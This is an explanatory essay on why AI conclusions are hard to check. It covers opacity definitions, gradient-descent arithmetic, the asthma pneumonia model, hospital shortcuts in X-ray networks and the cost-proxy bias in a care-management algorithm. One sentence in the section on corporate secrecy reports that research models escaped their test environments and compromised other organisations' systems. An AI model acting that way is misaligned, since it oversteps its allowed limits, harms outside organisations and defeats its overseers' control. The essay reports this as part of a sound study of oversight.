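# Why people struggle to check what AI systems conclude, and how far the "black box" critique holds

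## What makes an AI system's conclusion hard to check

In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they cannot. Critics apply the term to modern artificial intelligence (AI). Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers come from automatic training rather than from a programmer. Such a system may read a chest X-ray, rank patients for extra care or prove a theorem, and its builders often cannot say why it produced that output. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand this, or why some models perform so well on new data.

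A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow everything that matters to how it reached its output. The black box critique is the claim that this opacity prevents people from properly checking, correcting or learning from what AI systems conclude.

Critics usually make three claims at once. The first is that a network's knowledge consists of statistical patterns spread over billions of numbers, so no single number stands for a rule someone could read. The second is that training pushes a system towards a good score on some metric, and that score may not be what people want. The third is that the chain of computation between a question and its answer is too long for anyone to trace. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* gives the usual version of this third claim, describing systems whose inner workings even the best experts cannot understand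 because each output takes billions of calculations. One of these claims can be true of a system when the others are not. For example, a short formula that anyone can read may still be designed to optimize the wrong metric.

The tasks that opacity is supposed to make harder also differ. Checking means deciding whether a particular conclusion is right. Correcting means finding what caused a wrong conclusion and removing it without breaking something else. Learning means gaining knowledge from the system that a person can use elsewhere. A doctor who doubts a network's reading of a scan can order a biopsy, which may settle whether there is a tumour. But the result won't show an engineer what to repair in the network or teach the doctor which features of the scan mattered.

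Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, present a current version of the critique in a 2026 editorial in *Science*, which TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes at some length. They focus mainly on how opacity may develop. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. Horvitz and West call the result "operational opacity", in which outcomes stay visible while the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain. They also describe "interactional opacity", which arises when AI systems communicate with one another in ways that drift from human language. The editorial offers concepts and a warning but no measurements. Horvitz and West ask for less understanding than critics often do. They don't expect people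 to understand every parameter, and they consider partial understanding worth having if it lets people catch risks early.

### How training sets the numbers

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and some added constants, which together are called the network's parameters.

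Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the standard procedure for training on labelled examples. Researchers choose the layout of the network and give the weights random starting values. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's prediction falls from the correct label. A training algorithm then takes an example, computes the loss, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. That set of slopes is the gradient. The algorithm moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

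new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step's size. The algorithm repeats the step over the training data until the loss stops falling much. The researchers then try the network on a test set of examples they kept out of training, and if it does well, they usually put it to use.

Suppose a network has only one weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. Let w start at 2, and let the training data contain the example x = 3, y = 9. The prediction is 6, and the loss, measured as squared error, is (9 − 6)² = 9. The slope of the loss at this point is −18, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step adds 0.18 to w, making it 2.18. The prediction rises to 6.54 and the loss drops to about 6.05. More steps bring w close to 3, and anyone can see that the finished model multiplies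 x by about 3.

With a second weight in series, the prediction becomes a × b × x. To fit the example, a × b only has to equal 3. Training might end near a = 1 and b = 3, or near a = 1.5 and b = 2, or with both weights negative, depending on where they started. Even with only two weights, the pattern is spread across both, so we can learn nothing from the value of a alone about how y depends on x. We also can't understand how a changes during training without looking at b, because the slope for a contains b as a factor. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback, in which each weight's step depends on the current values of potentially all the others and changes the conditions for the next step.

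The same arithmetic is relevant to the claim about metrics. Training adjusts a model only to increase or reduce one quantity, called the objective, which here is the loss. If the data allow a model to reach a low loss for a bad reason, nothing in the procedure favors a good one. This is why people worry about shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere, and about proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the ones people care about. These concerns also apply to language models, which developers first train to predict the next fragment of text and later reward for answers that score well with human raters or automatic tests. True answers will often score well on these objectives, but the objectives do not measure truth itself.

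### Reading the numbers would not be enough

Every step of a model's training is open to inspection. Textbooks give the update rule, and the developers have the code, the data and the final weights. The first difficulty is scale. Leading models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the politics of AI governance. A person reading one parameter per second without a break would need about 3,170 years to read 100 billion of them, and ten times as long to read a trillion.

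A language model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for each fragment of text it writes. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 3,000 years to do the calculations for a single fragment by hand. Many recent models use only part of their parameters for each fragment, which reduces the arithmetic but still leaves far too much to do by hand.

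The reader who finished would know each number but not what the numbers do together, for the same reason as in the two-weight case. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty to the interactions between the weights and the activations, which are the values that pass between units on a particular run.

Stein and Raidl argue that the people who train an AI system are little or no better placed than others to check its conclusions. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns a trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights developed as they did. Learning opacity persists even though machine learning researchers have the exact training rule, starting values and data, whereas meteorologists have to work from imperfect measurements and an approximate model of the atmosphere.

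Stein and Raidl explain the difficulty partly by the difference between knowing a rule and being able to foresee its consequences. Their example is a formula from population biology that turns each value x into 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Both results are easy to compute but very hard to guess beforehand. Stein and Raidl find something similar in neural networks. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing the method for randomly setting the starting weights shifted test error by up to 12%, and work by He and colleagues in which a network failed to converge with one method but trained successfully with another. Researchers have few principles for choosing such methods in advance and often guess.

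It is less clear how far this supports the black box critique. Stein and Raidl grant that the sensitivity depends on what one counts as a small change, and the experiments varied the training recipe, not the individual starting values. More importantly, someone could find out what a network's weights do without knowing how the network got them. Stein and Raidl think that progress on learning opacity would most likely help with prediction opacity, but they do not show that one requires the other. Their argument does show that publishing the training code and data would not, by itself, tell anyone what a model had learned.

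### What philosophers mean by opacity

The standard definition of opacity predates today's AI. The philosopher Paul Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, such as those physicists use when they cannot solve a system's equations on paper. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it is relevant to knowing whether the outcome is right. A process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all those elements, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought most computational science is opaque in this stronger sense, because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation.

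Under this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so the same proof may be opaque to a student and clear to a specialist. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that human minds are also often opaque to each other in this sense, and partly opaque to themselves. A critic who calls an AI system opaque therefore also needs to say which task suffers as a result, and why it suffers more than when people rely on a colleague's judgement.

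The weak point in Humphreys's account of opacity is deciding which elements of a process count as relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that if a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know the result of each, so the simulation no longer looks opaque. If it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that every addition matters. Durán and Formanek had proposed instead that a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart accepts that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks the definition is incomplete, because people also want to understand why an outcome arose. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems the better account for neural networks, because verifying a network's multiplications would confirm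 that the computer had multiplied correctly, which is seldom in doubt, without explaining why the network produced its output.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) divides transparency into three levels, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

- Algorithmic transparency (Creel also calls it functional) is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
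- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

Creel's examples show why one level of transparency cannot substitute for another. Programmers add patches to climate models because the patches work, not for any theoretical reason, until the overall rules become hard to state. The models then lose algorithmic transparency, even though people wrote the software by hand. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code won't reveal this; the investigator has to know about the run. Reading the code is also not enough to check the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. If the scores are based on past arrests, and police arrest some groups more often for the same conduct, the fault is in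 the data.

Creel argues that size and complexity make a computation opaque, correcting Humphreys, who sometimes attributed opacity to speed. A pocket calculator also works too fast to watch, but a programmer can read a record of the calculation afterwards. Even a complete record of a large computation may take longer than a lifetime to read, and the reader may still be unable to say how much each step contributed.

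Researchers know a neural network's learning algorithm, and for a small network they could also trace an image through every unit and predict how the network will classify it. But in Creel's account, they don't know the *learned* algorithm, which would explain why these weights sort images correctly and what each unit adds. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, judges that networks also fall short on structural transparency, because nobody can tell whether or how the arrangement of weights carries out any high-level rule.

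### Being unable to look, and not understanding what one sees

Creel sets aside opacity that comes from concealment, but in public debate people easily confuse it with the kind Creel examines. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand a system they can inspect. And machine learning at scale may produce a system that even skilled people with full access cannot interpret.

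Each source of opacity calls for a different response. Disclosure, or inspectors with a right of entry, can overcome secrecy. A court or hospital that lacks technical skill can hire experts. Neither measure helps when a system is opaque because of its scale. People easily mistake one source for another, as the example of COMPAS shows. American courts use this tool to estimate the chance of reoffending. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reports that COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, and that its documentation suggests its workings are not too complex to follow.

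Secrecy is still a problem for the most advanced systems. Holz observes in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026) that much of the evidence about their abilities and risks stays inside the companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified those events on their own. Much of this secrecy comes from ordinary corporate confidentiality rather than the black box nature of AI, and rules on access could change it.

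When a network's weights are available, people can look at any part of it, but they do not understand what they see. Duede stresses that the mathematical details are fully open to inspection. One can write out the whole function as nested layers, each applied to the output of the one before, and fill in every number. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, or to build models people can read. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work in the field, thought it accurate in 2024 to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work". The remark appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, whose campaigners have a case to make, but it matches Beisbart's more neutral summary.

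AI systems have one advantage over human experts, which is that their internal workings can be tested directly. Researchers can stop a neural network partway through a decision, copy it, change one connection and run the decision again, which nobody can do with an official's brain. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on government use of AI, argues that such inspection could eventually allow a closer review of a system's reasons than courts can give a human administrator's. The argument depends on interpretability methods that work, and the paper concedes that experts still dispute when the findings from these methods are meaningful. Because researchers can already inspect the network, they can work on learning to interpret it.

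### Checking the process and checking the result

Most of the discussion so far concerns checking the process by which a system reached its conclusion. People can also check the result by testing the conclusion directly. If a system outputs that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, a schoolchild can confirm it by multiplying, without knowing how the system found the factors. Biologists can similarly compare data with the predictions of AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, though this check gives less certainty. Beisbart notes that such comparisons indicate that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate.

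People can establish trust in a scientific instrument without understanding how it works. Doboszewski and Elder apply this familiar point to images of black holes, which astronomers make from so little telescope data that many different pictures would fit. They conclude that an opaque method can be reliable there, provided that other methods supply independent checks. Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify believing an opaque system's next output, but scientists do rely on such records.

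Creel replies that scientists often have no independent way to verify a computation's result. The force of this reply depends on how often that is true, which varies by subject. Anyone can check a factorisation conclusively by multiplying the factors. A prediction that a patient will die can be compared with what happens, but perhaps too late to help the patient. There may never be a direct test of a claim about the climate a century from now, or about which of two policies would have worked better. A test set helps only with cases that resemble it. If its examples come from the same hospitals or websites as the training data, a model that relies on a shortcut will pass.

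Whether a check is independent matters as much as whether one is available. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of astronomers who use simulations of hot plasma to interpret Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Those simulations are themselves opaque, in that modellers do not fully understand why they succeed or fail. A network trained on their output would inherit this problem, and its agreement with the simulations would provide little evidence about the black hole.

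The two kinds of checking often work in sequence. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the expansion of the universe, ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and got different outputs. When they investigated the difference, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. Comparing the results exposed the fault, and the scientists then needed access to the process to repair it. Comparison works just as well with a neural network, but there is no faulty line of code to find afterwards, so opacity hinders correction more than it hinders checking.

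Learning may suffer most. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), an article in *Nature*, warns of a science in which "we produce more but understand less". Schliesser reports a similar concern from the mathematician Terence Tao, who values working slowly towards a proof, including the dead ends, because people learn the subject's tools as they do it. A correct result presented without the steps that led to it can pass every test without making people any better at finding the next one.

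## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a large multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) gives the best-known account of the project.

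The project's most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a much older method that adds up a fixed weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77. But the researchers judged the network too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

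The reason came from another method being tested, which produced if-then rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than those without. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk was much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

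Opacity did not cause this mistake, since logistic regression, a readable model, had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could correct the regression by changing one weight. They were sure the neural network had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients. But they worried that the network might have learned other patterns like it. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers could look for such patterns in the readable models, but they had no good way to know how many the network had learned.

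### How treatment can reverse an apparent risk

These invented numbers show how the asthma pattern can arise. Suppose asthma doubles the risk of death from pneumonia, and intensive care cuts anyone's risk by three quarters. Suppose also that doctors send nine in ten patients with asthma to intensive care, but only one in ten patients without it.

| Patients | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths without it | All deaths |
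|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| 10,000 without asthma | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 925 of 10,000 (9.25%) |

At either level of care, asthma patients die twice as often as other patients. But their overall death rate is lower, because so many of them get the better treatment. A model given data on asthma but not on treatment will therefore rate asthma as protective. Its forecast is accurate under current practice. But if the hospital used it to send all 1,000 asthma patients home, we would expect about 200 of them to die instead of 65.

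The models were trained to predict deaths under the care that patients actually received, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to them at home. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable for the intensity of care and retraining, after which the model would probably show that asthma raises the risk. This would work for the invented numbers, since it amounts to comparing patients within one column of the table. It is harder in practice because nobody knows what care a patient will get when they arrive, so the hospital would have to use the model to estimate the risk without intensive care. For asthma patients, that estimate would rest on the few who did not receive intensive care, and doctors may have decided they didn't need it because their illness was mild.

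### A model people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if they survive, so E[y], the expected value of y, is the probability of death. The function g turns that probability, p, into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is a baseline, and each x is one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature. Each f is a curve that training fits to the data. In logistic regression, every f has to be a straight line.

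Since the model only adds its terms, a graph of the age curve shows everything that age contributes to any patient's score. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, being 86 raises it by about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C raises it by at least 1. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever scores about −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a 30% chance of death. A 40-year-old with no fever scores −2.47, or about 8%.

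The full model also had ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, which people can read as heat maps. Together with the 46 terms for single facts, the model had 56 graphs. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees.

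The asthma pattern appeared again in its own graph. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the overall predictions. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained both. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes later edits to a pneumonia model of this kind that changed the asthma term and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk at around age 86.

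In a neural network, the asthma input goes to many units, each of which mixes it with other inputs before applying a fixed function. The effect of asthma can therefore differ from patient to patient, depending on their age, temperature and other inputs, so there is no single asthma graph to redraw. An engineer could set every weight on the asthma input to zero, but the network might still identify many asthma patients from related inputs such as wheezing. An additive model can have the same problem, since its chronic lung disease term might carry part of the asthma effect, but a reader can see and edit that term too.

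Additive models also become harder to review as they grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 facts about each patient, and the model had over 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best tree-based method, with an AUC of 0.783. They showed the six largest terms for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model. A doctor can use these to see why one patient has a high score, but someone looking for another rule like the asthma one would still have thousands of graphs to check.

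Even a clear graph does not show why risk rises or falls. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67. Caruana and colleagues thought retirement and changes in health insurance might be responsible, but could not tell whether the jump reflected these, some unmeasured factor or chance. They stress that the model describes correlations and that experts have to work out the causes.

### Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

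The pneumonia project's inputs had names and medical meanings, whereas an image network's inputs are pixels. A small X-ray image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve showing how risk varies with the brightness of one pixel. Medical image analysis therefore relies heavily on neural networks, and researchers have often found shortcuts in these networks by testing them on images from other hospitals.

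*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

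A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system. To test whether pneumonia networks used such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals' images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital to predict the disease, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

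During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. A network could then predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. They trained a network the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

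DeGrave and colleagues report that the network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but fell to 0.76 on images from the region around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set gave a similar drop, from 0.995 to 0.70. The second drop was a surprise because the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and research team.

DeGrave and colleagues then mapped which parts of an image most affected the network's output. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the image's edges, as well as the lungs. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. They concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs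 of the disease.

Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The search found them in a popular public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

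### Shortcuts in current medical models

Zech and DeGrave both used a network design with about seven million parameters. Many newer medical systems are built on foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. These models still show signs of relying on shortcuts.

The closest current parallel to the asthma case involves collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a network can score well by detecting the treatment, but emergency department patients who need the diagnosis usually have no drain yet. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five of them detected collapsed lungs better when a drain was visible, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision score adjusted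 for how rare the condition is. The sixth performed close to chance on most conditions.

The gap may be smaller in some models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the internal values of one of the six, MedCLIP. Their AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The paper cites an earlier study of an older network that found 0.940 and 0.770, although the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The researchers also found errors in the labels, including drains in three of the five "no drain" images they inspected.

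Pathology models examine microscope images of tissue, and the look of these images varies with each laboratory's stains and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the error could often be traced to similar-looking images from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that for nine of the ten models, researchers could predict the hospital from the model's internal values with 93% to 99% accuracy.

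Researchers now score pathology models on a robustness index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as a measure of how far biology, rather than the hospital, determines which images a model treats as similar. In a test of 20 models, scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) reports that extra training raised the index for every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. After this training, scores tended towards about 0.9, and the models lost little of their ability to tell tissue classes apart.

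*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that a model can also encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information to make a diagnosis. It cites an experiment in which a researcher filtered hospital information out of one pathology model's internal values. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the model's success did not depend on knowing the hospital. The review also warns that such filtering can discard useful information, because hospitals may differ in how ill their patients are.

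Tests of general-purpose models that accept both text and images may themselves contain the shortcut. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on questions about images but withheld the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks, often while describing images that did not exist. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray, though these results do not show that the leading models ignore images when they have them.

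### Readable models or outside tests

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can read. The usual alternative is to add a second model that explains an unreadable one. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original model, we could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

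Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Three short rules using age, sex and the number of past offences predicted reoffending in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped Rudin's team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models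 are on the same task.

The pneumonia project gives mixed support to this view of accuracy. The additive model did very well on the dataset where the neural network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for the dataset where the gap was 0.09. If that gap was real and no readable model could close it, logistic regression would have given low risk scores to more of the patients who were going to die. The researchers knowingly accepted this loss of accuracy to avoid a danger whose size they could not measure.

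The case for readable models is weaker for images. Rudin grants that neural networks have brought large gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. A simple model can still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also tried logistic regression on features that another network had extracted from the X-rays, and its performance dropped just as much at new hospitals.

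Tests at outside hospitals can also expose shortcuts without anyone opening the model. Rudin says that a readable model, or even an explanation method, would have kept the problem in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues from going unnoticed, but they did notice it, and the drop in Indiana was one of the main signs. Testing on held-back images from the training hospitals can't replace tests at outside hospitals. Yet *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that only 18.8% of the studies it covered did any outside testing.

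Outside tests can also miss shortcuts that work everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray at both groups of hospitals. If either correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network could use it and still pass. Zech and colleagues also warn about patterns that come from common medical practice, such as chest drains.

For this reason, the asthma pattern would probably have passed an outside test. Asthma patients would have died less often at any hospital that also sent them to intensive care, just as the network predicted. Repairing the model would even have lowered its score. With the invented numbers above, ranking patients by asthma alone gives an AUC of about 0.51 if asthma counts as protective and 0.49 if it counts as dangerous. A test at a hospital that gave asthma patients no extra care could have revealed the problem.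 Otherwise, the harm would have appeared only after doctors began using the model to decide whom to send home.

The researchers could still have found the pattern without examining the network's internals, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. DeGrave's marker swap worked this way, and *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits real X-rays so that researchers can see how a model's output changes. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs, so the researchers could have tested each one. The results would have covered only the patients and combinations they tried, whereas the graph in an additive model covers every patient.

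With either method, someone would still have had to recognise that the answer was dangerous. The 46 recorded facts did not include intensive care, so studying the model or its test scores could not have revealed why asthma patients were surviving. People who knew how hospitals treated these patients had to supply that explanation.

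## The health programme that ranked patients by expected cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Patients in them get extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, which should help prevent medical crises. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, commercial tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

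The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from it.

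Outsiders can seldom study these products because the companies that sell them keep the details private. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with its inputs and the patients' later medical records and bills. They also knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which turned out to matter most. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis.

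### Comparing patients with the same score

If a score measures need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. In symbols:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

Here R is the score and H measures the patient's health in the year the score refers to. Anyone with both the scores and the health records can run this test, whether the algorithm is a short formula or a huge neural network.

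Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

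They then estimated how much the disparity affected access to the programme. In a simulation, they replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which is information no algorithm has in advance. The 46.5% is therefore a better guide to the size of the disparity than to what a repaired algorithm would achieve.

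### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no sign of bias.

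Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Every patient in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. Some Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes.

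*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a mathematical paper on proxies, writes a goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy. For this algorithm, the equation is:

need = cost + error

If we express need as the price of the care a patient ought to receive, the error is the price of the care they go without. An error of the same size for everyone would do no harm, because adding the same amount to every patient's cost leaves the ranking unchanged. The harm comes from an error that differs between groups. When scores predict cost correctly in both groups, the average need of patients with score R in a given group is:

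average need = R + average error in that group

At equal scores, the groups' needs therefore differ by exactly as much as their average errors do.

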